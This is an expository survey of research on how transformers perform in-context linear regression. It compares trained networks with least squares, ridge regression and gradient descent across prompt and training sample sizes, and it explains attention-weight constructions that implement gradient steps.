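# Gradient descent as the algorithm transformers learn for in-context regression, and how the result depends on sample size

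## Linear regression inside a prompt, and the sample sizes that matter

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to solve a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. For example, a large language model given a few French words with their English translations, followed by the word *chien*, will continue with *dog*. Any learning must therefore happen in the forward pass, the single run of computation that turns a prompt into a prediction. Most models with this ability are transformers, the neural network architecture behind current language models.

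The mechanism of in-context learning is hard to study in natural language because nobody can write down the ideal answer to an arbitrary prompt. Linear regression is easier because statisticians know which answer is best and know several algorithms that compute or approximate it, including gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression. Since 2022 several groups have argued that a transformer trained on many small regression problems runs one of these algorithms in its forward pass. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) call the idea that each layer carries out one step of gradient descent "still-debated" in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a survey of the field's open problems. The debate is hard to settle partly because the algorithms' predictions, which differ considerably when a prompt contains few examples, are almost the same when it contains many.

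### The standard experiment

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set up the experiment that later work has mostly followed. To make each training prompt, they draw a hidden task vector w with d coordinates, n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and a query input x′. Each input x gets the label y = w·x, and other versions of the experiment add noise of variance σ² to the labels. The prompt lists the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and ends with x′. The network predicts the label of x′, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. Each prompt uses a new w. In practice the network predicts every label in the prompt from the pairs before it, so one training run covers all prompt lengths up to the maximum.

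The network was a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 family with 9.5 million parameters. It started from random weights and was not trained on text. With d = 20, it trained for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, or 32 million prompts in total. Testing held the weights fixed and used new task vectors. The network counts as having learned linear functions in context if its average error on these new tasks is small. Its error was close to that of least squares.

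Papers scale this problem differently, so all figures below use inputs x ~ N(0, I) and task vectors w ~ N(0, I/d), which give the signal w·x a variance of 1. Excess error is the expected squared error on a new query minus the variance of the label noise, which no method can remove. A predictor that always outputs zero therefore has an excess error of 1. Garg and colleagues draw w from N(0, I), which makes the signal's variance d times as large, so their squared errors and noise variances need dividing by d.

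### What attention averages

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the prompt. An attention layer updates each vector by adding a weighted average of "value" vectors computed from the other positions. To get the weights, the layer takes the inner product of a "query" vector at the position being updated with a "key" vector at each of the other positions. It then applies the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one.

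In a regression prompt, the relevant position is the one holding x′. In simplified terms, the layer can average the labels yᵢ of the n examples there, giving more weight to examples whose xᵢ resembles x′. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) compares this to kernel smoothing, a classical method that predicts from nearby data points, except that training determines what counts as nearby. Most of the theory concerns linear attention, which drops the softmax and weights each example by a plain inner product. The weights can then be negative, and the output is a simple polynomial in the prompt.

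### The solvers

Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the inputs, and y the vector of labels. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients that minimise ‖y − Xw‖². When n ≥ d the solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

When n < d, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the examples exactly. OLS here means the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Without noise, this is the projection of the true w onto the span of the inputs.

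Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on large coefficients, which gives

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

As λ shrinks to zero, ridge regression turns into minimum-norm OLS.

Gradient descent avoids the matrix inverse and corrects a running estimate instead. On the loss ‖y − Xw‖²/(2n) with step size η, each step is

w(t+1) = w(t) + (η/n) Xᵀ(y − Xw(t)).

Starting from w(0) = 0, the first step gives w(1) = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the query x′ is (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x′). This is an average of the labels weighted by inner products with the query. Linear attention produces the same form, and the identification of attention with gradient descent is based on this match.

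Gradient descent started from zero converges to OLS. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX/n with eigenvalue s, t steps of size η move the estimate a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ of the way to the least-squares solution. If η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue, this fraction tends to 1 wherever s is positive. Where s is zero, the examples carry no information and the estimate stays at zero. The limit therefore fits the examples as well as possible and has no component outside the space they span, and only the minimum-norm solution has both properties. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the short proof. Ridge regression with penalty λ covers a fraction s/(s + λ/n) of the same distance. Both methods get close to the least-squares solution in directions where s is large and fall short where it is small, so gradient descent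 stopped early behaves much like ridge regression.

Weak directions make gradient descent slow. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies each step by a fixed matrix P:

w(t+1) = w(t) + (1/n) P Xᵀ(y − Xw(t)).

The ideal P would be the inverse of XᵀX/n, which reaches the OLS solution in a single step when n ≥ d. But this inverse changes with every prompt, so a fixed matrix learned in training can't match it each time. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey et al., 2024) shows that one layer of linear attention essentially reduces to a single learned matrix Γ, which takes the place of P in the prediction x′ᵀ Γ (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. How well one fixed matrix can work across prompts depends on how much XᵀX/n varies between them, which in turn depends on n and d.

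### Which solver is best

For squared error, no predictor beats the average of the query's label given everything in the prompt. With a Gaussian prior on w, ridge regression computes exactly that average. Given the examples, the log-probability of a candidate w is, up to a constant,

−‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) − d‖w‖²/2.

This describes a Gaussian, so its mean is at its peak, which can be found by minimising ‖y − Xw‖² + dσ²‖w‖². This is ridge regression with λ = dσ², and no transformer can have a lower average error on this task distribution. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact as a test by varying the noise and checking whether the penalty that best describes the network's predictions changes with it. When σ is zero, the penalty disappears and minimum-norm OLS becomes optimal, so noiseless experiments cannot distinguish the optimal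 predictor from minimum-norm OLS.

*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that if w can take any value, no estimator has a smaller worst-case excess error than OLS. Ridge regression does better on average only because it uses information about how large w tends to be. A network that matches ridge regression must have learned this information, and the noise level, from its training data.

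### Four sample sizes

"Sample size" can mean four things in this experiment. A prompt has n examples in d dimensions. Training uses N prompts, and those prompts draw on k distinct task vectors, which can be far fewer than N if tasks repeat. (The letters vary between papers: Lu and colleagues write n for the number of training prompts, and Garg and colleagues write k for the examples in a prompt.)

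Lu and colleagues found which ratios matter, at least for one layer of linear attention:

- The context ratio α = n/d is the number of prompt examples per dimension. Estimating d unknown coefficients takes a number of examples proportional to d.
- The task ratio κ = k/d measures task variety. To estimate the covariance of the task distribution, training needs a number of distinct tasks that also grows like d.
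- The training-prompt ratio τ = N/d² has a square in it because the learned matrix has about d² entries to estimate.

These quantities can differ by orders of magnitude within one experiment. In the main run of Garg and colleagues, every prompt had its own task vector, so κ was 1.6 million and τ was 80,000, while a test prompt with 40 examples had α = 2. Training data was effectively unlimited, but each prompt contained little data. A result about "many samples" in one of these senses may not hold in the others.

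### Few, comparable and many examples

When n is greater than d + 1, the excess error of OLS comes entirely from label noise. It equals σ² times the expected trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹, which for Gaussian inputs gives the textbook formula

σ²d/(n − d − 1).

Mourtada shows that no input distribution can bring the worst-case error below σ²d/(n − d + 1), so Gaussian inputs are close to the easiest case.

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives the exact error for prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. Averaged over w and with the noise floor subtracted, the error is (1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1) for n < d − 1. The first term comes from the part of w outside the span of the inputs, and the second comes from fitting noise. The expected error is infinite at n = d − 1, d and d + 1, because XᵀX has eigenvalues close to zero near that point and inverting them magnifies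 the noise without limit. If the labels are noiseless, the error instead falls from 1 to 0 as n goes from 0 to d.

Ridge regression has no such peak. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derive its error in the limit where n and d grow together. For the inputs used here, and with the optimal penalty, their result works out to

½[1 − α − σ² + √((1 − α − σ²)² + 4σ²)].

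Setting σ² = 0.25 and letting n and d grow at a fixed ratio gives these excess errors:

| Context ratio α | Minimum-norm OLS | Optimal ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

When n is far below d, the solvers agree because the prompt contains little information about the regression weights, and neither does much better than predicting zero. They also agree in the long-context regime, where α → ∞, because the prompt then determines the weights almost completely. In that regime, the error of OLS is about σ²/α and the ridge penalty hardly matters.

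The choice of solver matters in the proportional regime, where n and d grow together at fixed α. At this noise level, OLS does worse than always predicting zero for every α between 0.75 and 1.25, while ridge regression improves steadily as α grows. The behavior of gradient descent also depends on α. By the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory, the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n spread between (1 − 1/√α)² and (1 + 1/√α)² when α exceeds 1. At α = 100 the range is 0.81 to 1.21, so XᵀX/n is close to the identity for every prompt, and one step of size 1 goes most of the way to the least-squares solution. At α = 2 the range is 0.09 to 2.91, and a step size small enough not to overshoot in the direction of the largest eigenvalue covers only about 3% of the distance in the direction of the smallest. One step, many steps and an exact solution then give different predictions, which an experiment can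 distinguish.

### An algorithm or a fit to the training data

A network could do well on this task without learning a regression algorithm. If training uses only k task vectors, the predictor with the lowest training error stores all k and averages them, giving most weight to those that fit the prompt. Lu and colleagues point out that this predictor handles new tasks well only when k is exponentially large in d. Even at d = 20, Garg and colleagues estimate that using the best of 32 million stored vectors would leave an error of around 0.2, a fifth of the signal's variance. Low error on training tasks is therefore weak evidence of a regression algorithm, much weaker than low error on new tasks.

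A procedure can work for every w and still not be a general solver, because it may depend on the training data in other ways. Zhao gives preconditioning as an example: a matrix suited to the input covariance in training may slow convergence or do harm under another covariance. A general solver would work out the covariance from the prompt. The distinction matters in practice because researchers who knew which algorithm a network runs could predict its errors on prompts they have not tried. For instance, a network running plain OLS on noisy prompts would fail badly near n = d, while one running well-tuned ridge regression would not.

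## How closely trained transformers match least squares and ridge regression

The earliest evidence about which algorithm a transformer learns comes from its predictions alone. Researchers give the same prompts to a trained transformer and several textbook algorithms, then compare their predictions. Two papers from 2022 did this in detail for linear regression, and later work has confirmed and qualified their results.

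### The error curve

Garg and colleagues compared their 12-layer network with OLS and two simpler predictors. One averages the labels of the three inputs nearest to the query. The other estimates w as (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is one step of gradient descent from zero with step size 1.

The labels had no noise, so OLS recovers w exactly once n reaches d = 20. The network's error stayed close to the OLS curve at every prompt length up to 40. It was 0.02 at n = 20 and 0.0006 at n = 40. Both simpler predictors did far worse. The expected error of the one-step estimate is (d + 1)/n, or 0.53 at n = 40, and the best possible step size lowers it only to (d + 1)/(n + d + 1), or 0.34. The network therefore does much more than a single gradient step on these prompts.

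When n is less than d, many coefficient vectors fit the examples, and the error alone doesn't show which one the network's predictions match. Garg and colleagues therefore held the examples fixed and computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query. For a linear predictor, this gradient is the vector of estimated coefficients. Over 1,280 random prompts, it pointed almost exactly along the projection of w onto the span of the inputs, which is the minimum-norm solution. The network also predicted close to zero when the query was orthogonal to every example, as minimum-norm OLS does.

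### Sparse tasks and altered prompts

The same team trained another network on sparse tasks, in which only 3 of the 20 coordinates of w are non-zero. Lasso uses this sparsity, which OLS ignores, by penalizing the absolute values of the coefficients, setting many of them to exactly zero. With 5 examples, the network's error was 0.58, against 0.62 for Lasso and an expected 0.75 for minimum-norm OLS. With 10 examples, the figures were 0.09, 0.08 and 0.50. Training on different tasks had led the same architecture to learn a different predictor.

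Garg and colleagues then tested the original network, without retraining, on prompts unlike those it had trained on. The most informative change was adding label noise, because OLS and ridge regression respond to it differently near n = d. When the noise variance was a twentieth of the signal variance, the network's error peaked near n = d, as the OLS error does, and closely matched the OLS error at other prompt lengths.

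Other changes produced errors that OLS would not make. OLS still has zero error on 40 noiseless examples when the inputs are rescaled. But when Garg and colleagues tripled the inputs, the network's error at n = 40 rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Dividing the inputs by three raised it to 0.30, while tripling w raised it only to 0.028. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the network matched OLS up to 10 examples and then stopped improving.

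### Measuring agreement directly

Two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree on individual prompts. Akyürek and colleagues therefore measured disagreement itself, in two ways. The squared prediction difference compares what algorithms A and B predict for the same query after the same examples:

SPD(A, B) = E[(A(x′) − B(x′))²].

The implicit linear weight difference compares coefficients. To get the network's implied coefficients, they kept the examples fixed, collected its predictions on many queries and fitted a linear function to them. The measure is the squared distance between the two coefficient vectors:

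ILWD(A, B) = E‖ŵ_A − ŵ_B‖².

The two measures are equal if both predictors are linear in the query and the inputs come from N(0, I). They can differ when the network's predictions are not linear.

Their main network had 16 layers and vectors of width 512, and it trained on prompts of 40 pairs with 8-dimensional inputs. They compared it with OLS, ridge regression, nearest neighbours, one gradient step on all the examples, and one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the estimate after each example. On noiseless prompts, both measures of disagreement with OLS (scaled by dimension) were below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The other algorithms matched the network clearly less well. With fewer than 8 examples, the network's predictions consistently matched the minimum-norm solution.

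The match was not exact, however. In an appendix, Akyürek and colleagues checked how well a linear function of the query fits the network's predictions. The fit was imperfect for prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, and it improved as examples were added. OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent all give predictions that are exactly linear in the query, so the network can't be running any of them exactly on short prompts.

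### The ridge penalty follows the training noise

Akyürek and colleagues next added noise to the training labels, varying both the noise and the typical size of w, which together set the Bayes-optimal ridge penalty. They compared the network with ridge regression by averaging the squared difference between their predictions over prompts with n < d. In every setting, the Bayes-optimal penalty gave the closest match, so the best-matching penalty increased with the noise.

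Garg's network, by contrast, was trained on noiseless data and behaved like unpenalised OLS even on noisy prompts. Together, the two results suggest that a network learns its penalty from the noise in its training data.

*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) confirmed and extended the match with ridge regression, as Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) report in *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning*. A GPT-2-style network performed comparably to optimally tuned ridge regression at all prompt lengths. In a second experiment, each prompt had one of two noise levels. The network still performed comparably to ridge regression tuned for each level, which no single fixed penalty could do, so it must have extracted some information about the noise from the prompt.

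### Depth and width

Akyürek and colleagues trained networks of different depths on noiseless prompts with d = 8, again averaging the results over n < d. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though still not close to it. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched OLS. Increasing the width produced a similar sequence. The researchers call these changes "algorithmic phase transitions."

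That name may be too strong, because each phase is defined only by which algorithm on a short list was the closest match. The only gradient methods on the list were a single step and a single pass. Since gradient descent stopped early resembles ridge regression, a network taking one gradient step per layer could also look like ridge regression at two to four layers. This reading is plausible because the labels had no noise, so a ridge penalty could only increase the error. A single iterative algorithm that gets further with more layers explains the depth results about as well as a switch between algorithms does.

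The width results are evidence against one mechanism for ridge regression, the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a matrix inverse one example at a time. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can use this formula, but their construction stores d × d matrices in the network's vectors, so the width it needs grows like d². When d was 8, trained networks already behaved much like ridge regression at width 16. A single 8 × 8 matrix has 64 entries, so training must have found a more compact method. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) raise a similar doubt about Akyürek's construction for gradient descent, because nothing shows that training finds those weights.

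### Probing the hidden states

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for traces of the computation inside a network trained with d = 4. They trained small models, called probes, to recover the OLS coefficients and the vector Xᵀy from the frozen network's hidden vectors. Both gradient descent and the closed-form solution use Xᵀy.

The probes recovered both Xᵀy, which became readable around layer 7, and the coefficients, which became readable around layer 12. A probe with a hidden layer did better than a linear one, so the network encodes these quantities non-linearly, unlike the constructions in the proofs. As a control, the team trained a network on prompts that all shared the same w, which requires no in-context learning. Probes recovered the targets much less accurately from that network, so the power of the probes alone does not explain their success on the original one.

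This is evidence that the network builds up something like a regression solution over its layers. The evidence doesn't favour one solver over another, because gradient descent and closed-form regression both compute Xᵀy before the coefficients.

### How exact the match is

Later papers have looked more closely at the small gap that remains between transformers and OLS. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a GPT-2-style network with d = 20 and 40 examples per prompt. Even on prompts like those in training, its error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of OLS, and it failed on inputs from directions left out of training. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that the mean squared error of transformers stops falling at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above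 what gradient descent achieves.

These ratios are so large partly because the labels have no noise. OLS is then exact up to rounding error, so even a small gap produces a large ratio. On noisy prompts with σ² = 0.25 and α = 2, OLS has an excess error of about 0.25, and a gap of 10⁻⁵ would be negligible.

The gap still matters for identifying the algorithm. Gradient descent limited to a fixed number of steps would have a plateau, but an exact solver would not. Liu and colleagues also found that their transformers struggled to learn even element-wise multiplication precisely. A network whose arithmetic is this imprecise can only approximate any textbook solver.

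### How many examples the prompts contained

Comparing predictions only works where the candidate algorithms disagree, and this depends on α. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, show the problem at the far end of the range. They trained transformers to fit lines y = ax + b from prompts of 41 points. Many of the networks, some of them small, had almost no error on prompts like those in training. But simply averaging the three nearest neighbours gave an error of only 0.03, against 2.19 for always predicting zero. With so many examples in one dimension, low error says little about the method. (Naim and colleagues argue from failures outside the training range that their networks do not run linear regression.)

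The table gives the number of examples available for a prediction in each experiment.

| Experiment | d | n | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, linear and sparse tasks | 20 | up to 40 | up to 2 |
| Garg and colleagues, other dimensions and network sizes | 10 to 50 | 2d | 2 |
| Garg and colleagues, trained on neural-network tasks and tested on linear ones | 20 | up to 100 | up to 5 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, match with OLS | 8 | up to 39 | up to 4.9 |
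| Akyürek and colleagues, noise and depth | 8 | below 8 | below 1 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, width | 8 and 16 | below d | below 1 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, probing | 4 | up to 40 | up to 10 |
| von Oswald and colleagues, most experiments | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Hill and colleagues | 20 | up to 40 | up to 2 |
| Naim and colleagues | 1 | up to 40 | up to 40 |

The experiments of 2022 mostly ran at α between 0 and 2. Some went higher, because Akyürek and colleagues used the same prompt length whatever the dimension, and Garg's neural-network tasks used longer prompts. But the results on noise, depth and width that distinguish one solver from another all come from prompts with α below 1. Examples far outnumbered dimensions only in side experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, such as the probing at d = 4 and an appendix test of network size that used 40-pair prompts at dimensions down to 1. The long-context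 regime became a general assumption mainly with later theorems about single attention layers.

The difference matters most for claims about a single gradient step. On noiseless prompts in high dimension, one step of the best size leaves an error of 1/(1 + α), which is 0.33 at α = 2, 0.17 at α = 5 and 0.01 at α = 100. A theorem can therefore show that one step is nearly optimal for long contexts without explaining why deep networks match OLS at α = 2.

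### Same predictions, different algorithms

Even at a well-chosen α, a close match doesn't identify an algorithm, because different computations can lead to the same answer. On noiseless prompts with α = 2 and large d, gradient descent with a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n comes very close to OLS. After 200 steps, the mean squared difference between their predictions is less than 10⁻⁵. Garg's network differed from OLS by 0.0006, so its predictions at n = 40 could not show whether it was closer to OLS or to gradient descent. Twelve steps of a fixed size would be much less accurate than the network, which rules out plain gradient descent at one step per layer. The network could still be using a faster iterative method or a closed-form one.

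*Transformers as Statisticians* proves that a transformer whose depth grows only logarithmically can approximate least squares well enough to reach the best possible error rate, dσ²/n. Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones, so they do not establish how closely trained transformers match least squares.

Abedsoltan and colleagues fixed a transformer's key, query and value matrices to the identity instead of training them. When trained on the same tasks, this simplified network performed comparably to a GPT-2-style one on linear regression, with either one or two noise levels, and on several other problems. The similar error curves are therefore weak evidence of how either network uses attention.

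In a simple case, training can produce a solver that isn't gradient descent. Hagiwara (2026) studied regression with one input variable, where the slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Hagiwara built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes this formula. The first layer subtracts the means, and the second computes the covariance and the variance. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector by its own standard deviation, then does the division. A network trained with a penalty favouring small weights used the same scheme. Gradient descent would reach the same slope by repeated multiplication and addition, so Hagiwara had to look inside the network to determine which method it used.

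Hagiwara's setting was favourable to this result because the attention had no softmax and the training target was the least-squares prediction itself. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) warns that conclusions about algorithms in simplified models may not carry over to standard transformers. One advantage of simplified models is that researchers can compare the trained weights of a single linear attention layer with those that would carry out a gradient step, as von Oswald and colleagues did.

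## How one attention layer carries out a step of gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that make one layer of linear attention give exactly the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. They then trained such a layer from small random weights and compared it with their construction.

### From the gradient to attention

Recall that one gradient step from w = 0 gives w(1) = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ and the prediction

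w(1)·x′ = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x′).

The left side computes the coefficients and then applies them to the query. The right side compares the query with each input and adds up the labels, weighted by these comparisons, without forming the coefficients. Both sides are the same sum, and linear attention can compute it in either order. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) describes the coefficients-first order in general terms. Each token adds the outer product of its value and key to a matrix, and the layer multiplies the query by that matrix. The entries of the matrix are "fast weights", which change with every prompt while the trained weights stay fixed.

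In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each example enters the layer as one token eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) with d + 1 entries. The query enters as (x′, 0), where the zero holds the place of the missing label. The layer updates every token by

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ (W_V eᵢ)(W_K eᵢ · W_Q eⱼ),

where i runs over the n examples. The four matrices do the following:

| Matrix | Effect |
|---|---|
| Query matrix W_Q | turns (x, y) into (x, 0) |
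| Key matrix W_K | turns (x, y) into (x, 0) |
| Value matrix W_V | turns (x, y) into (0, −y) |
| Projection matrix P | multiplies by η/n |

The inner product of key and query is then xᵢ·xⱼ, and the value contributes −yᵢ. The inputs stay as they were, and each label entry changes to

yⱼ − (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ) = yⱼ − w(1)·xⱼ.

At the query, the entry started at zero and is now −w(1)·x′. Multiplying by −1 gives the prediction.

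The minus sign makes it possible to stack layers. At each example, the update replaces the label y with its residual, y − w(1)·x. The second step of gradient descent uses these residuals as the first step used the labels, so a second identical layer carries out the second step. The network doesn't need to store w because it changes the data instead. Gradient descent can also start from some other w₀, if the value matrix computes w₀·x − y and the query token starts with −w₀·x′ in its last entry.

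Other weights carry out the same step, because only the products PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q affect the output. Doubling one product and halving the other also leaves the output unchanged. The step size η is part of the trained weights, so it is the same for all prompts. If W_KᵀW_Q contains a d × d matrix M in place of the identity, the layer takes a step preconditioned by Γ = ηMᵀ.

### A worked example

Take three examples in two dimensions: (1, 0) with label 2, (0, 1) with label −1, and (1, 1) with label 1. The query is (1, −1) and η = 1.

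In the gradient calculation, the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ is 2(1, 0) − (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (3, 0). Dividing by n = 3 gives w(1) = (1, 0), so the prediction is (1, 0)·(1, −1) = 1.

For the attention version, W_Q and W_K are diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1, 0), W_V is diagonal with entries (0, 0, −1), and P is the identity divided by 3. The layer compares the query with each example:

| Input xᵢ | Label yᵢ | xᵢ·x′ | yᵢ(xᵢ·x′) | Label entry after the layer |
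|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 3, and a third of that is 1, so the query's last entry goes from 0 to −1. Reversing the sign gives 1, the same prediction as before.

The last column holds the residuals. A second layer multiplies them by the same inner products, which gives (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, and the query's entry falls to −5/3. The second gradient step likewise gives w(2) = (4/3, −1/3) and a prediction of 5/3.

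OLS gives (2, −1), which fits all three examples exactly and predicts 3 for the query. Gradient descent approaches this prediction slowly because the query lies along (1, −1), where XᵀX/n has eigenvalue 1/3, so each step closes only a third of the remaining gap. Along (1, 1), the eigenvalue is 1. One fixed step size can't suit both directions, since a step of size 3 would give the right answer at once here but would predict 3 for the query (1, 1), where the right answer is 1.

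The example also shows why the sum must leave out the query token. In the first layer the query's label entry is zero, so including it would not change the sum. In the second layer the entry is −1, so including it would add −1 × 2 to the sum of products and cancel the second step.

### A longer construction

The construction of Akyürek and colleagues uses the parts of a transformer differently. It keeps x and y in separate tokens, and it updates the coefficients after a single example with

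w′ = w − 2η[x(w·x − y) + λw],

where λ is a ridge penalty. The proof splits this update and the final prediction into nine operations, such as copying x into the next token, computing w·x, subtracting y and multiplying the result by x. One transformer layer can perform each operation.

Attention here copies numbers from one position to another, and the feed-forward part of each layer does nearly all of the arithmetic. The feed-forward part multiplies two small numbers a and b using the curvature of its activation function, GeLU, since GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b) is close to a constant times ab.

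The network stores w explicitly in its hidden vectors, whose size has to grow only in proportion to d. But it needs several layers for each example, so a network built this way would need hundreds of layers to process a 40-example prompt in one pass. The networks that Akyürek and colleagues trained had at most 16 layers. Linear attention handles all n examples in one layer because attention already sums over positions.

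### Comparing trained weights with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless prompts with n = d = 10, so α was 1. Each training step used 2,048 new prompts with uniform inputs and Gaussian task vectors. For comparison, they built a second layer from their construction and chose the step size that gave the lowest average loss over 10,000 tasks.

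The trained layer reached the same loss as the constructed one. That loss is high. For these inputs, the best single step leaves 49% of the label variance unexplained, while OLS would make no error at all. (The plotted loss is about 0.2, which does not fit the stated input range of −1 to 1. It does fit inputs between −½ and ½ with a loss of half the squared error, and the reported eigenvalues of XᵀX also point to the narrower range.)

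The team also compared the two layers' individual predictions on 10,000 new tasks, along with the gradients of those predictions with respect to the query. When the query is left out of the sum, both layers are linear in it, so these gradients are the coefficients each layer has implicitly fitted. During training, the cosine similarity of the gradients rose to almost 1, and the distances between gradients and between predictions became small.

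The trained weights also visibly matched the constructed ones in plots, once the free scaling between the two matrix products was corrected for. A layer that averaged the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either original layer. This supports the match because averaging two networks that reach the same predictions in different ways usually produces a network that performs poorly.

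Tests on rescaled inputs are informative because gradient descent with a fixed step size fails on them predictably. Doubling the inputs multiplies XᵀX by four, so a step tuned for the original inputs overshoots. For the inputs used here, the error rises to about five times the label variance, much worse than always predicting zero. Halving the inputs makes the step too small and leaves 78% of the variance. OLS would stay exact in both cases. Von Oswald and colleagues varied the input range from half to twice its training value, and the trained layer's loss followed that of gradient descent throughout. The two also behaved very similarly on normal, exponential and Laplace inputs.

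The researchers also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. The loss soon diverged, as it did for gradient descent with the same step size. Theory predicts this at α = 1. For standard Gaussian inputs in high dimension, the best single step has size ½ and the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n is about 4. Repeated steps stop converging when the product of these two values reaches 2, as it does here. When the researchers multiplied each update by 0.75, both methods reduced the loss steadily over 50 steps.

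A layer trained on a fixed set of 128 prompts did not match gradient descent, but one trained on more than 2,048 matched it almost perfectly. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends the comparison to a simplified model of systems that add retrieved documents to a prompt. Each token in this model has two input vectors instead of one, and the trained and constructed layers were again nearly indistinguishable on new tasks.

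These tests leave little doubt about what this layer computes. They are weaker evidence that transformers learn gradient descent in preference to other algorithms, because this layer can implement few others. Its output is at most a cubic polynomial in the entries of the prompt, so it cannot invert XᵀX. A gradient step is close to the best it can do, and later work proved that training reaches this solution under suitable conditions. Deeper networks can implement more algorithms, and those that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than plain gradient descent. A variant called GD++ describes their behaviour well.

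### What softmax changes

Standard transformers keep the softmax. Suppose the score of example i is sᵢ and all the scores are small. Softmax then gives the example a weight of about (1 + sᵢ − s̄)/n, where s̄ is the average score. Writing ȳ for the average label, the output is approximately

ȳ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)sᵢ.

The second term is close to a gradient step, but the first term, ȳ, does not depend on the query. Making the scores small also makes the second term small, so the layer has to amplify its output, which amplifies ȳ as well.

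A second attention head can remove the unwanted ȳ term. If its scores have the opposite sign, its output contains the same ȳ but the reverse of the gradient term, so subtracting one head's output from the other's cancels ȳ. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments at n = d = 10, one softmax head could not match gradient descent. Two heads came much closer, although training still had difficulty reaching the same loss, and their weights showed this kind of cancellation. Layer normalization also made the match worse.

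He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found the same arrangement in a more detailed study of training, *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. They trained softmax layers from random weights, in one case with d = 5 and 40 examples (α = 8). In layers with two or more heads, the heads split into positive and negative groups whose output weights summed to about zero. Together they approximated a gradient step with the averages removed. A single head instead learned a form of kernel smoothing and had a higher error.

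Softmax has an advantage when the prompt length changes. In linear attention, the factor η/n is fixed in the learned weights, so a layer trained on 10 examples takes a step twice as large as intended when given 20. Softmax attention weights always add up to one, and He and colleagues found that softmax layers worked well on prompts longer than those in training, where linear layers did poorly.

With very long prompts, one softmax head can be enough. Xu and Fang (2026) prove in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* that as n grows, the output of a suitably chosen head points in the direction of a gradient step on the population loss, the average loss over all possible examples, though the size of the step can vary with the query. For queries that are not too large, the mean squared distance of the attention average from its limit is at most proportional to the total variance of a token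 divided by n. With standard inputs, this ratio is about 1/α. The theorem therefore applies to long prompts, where ȳ averages out to zero, and it assumes hand-chosen weights. The experiments in which one head fell short used α = 1 and trained weights.

### Merging separate tokens

The construction needs xᵢ and yᵢ in the same token because each term in the attention sum multiplies a value and a key from the same position. If the input and its label are in different tokens, no term contains the product yᵢxᵢ. But Garg et al. and Akyürek et al. used separate tokens, and ordinary text also separates related items, such as a word and its translation. *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data* (2024) reports that one-layer transformers fail on prompts that put inputs and labels in separate tokens. This probably explains why the one-layer networks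 of Akyürek et al. did not closely match even a single gradient step.

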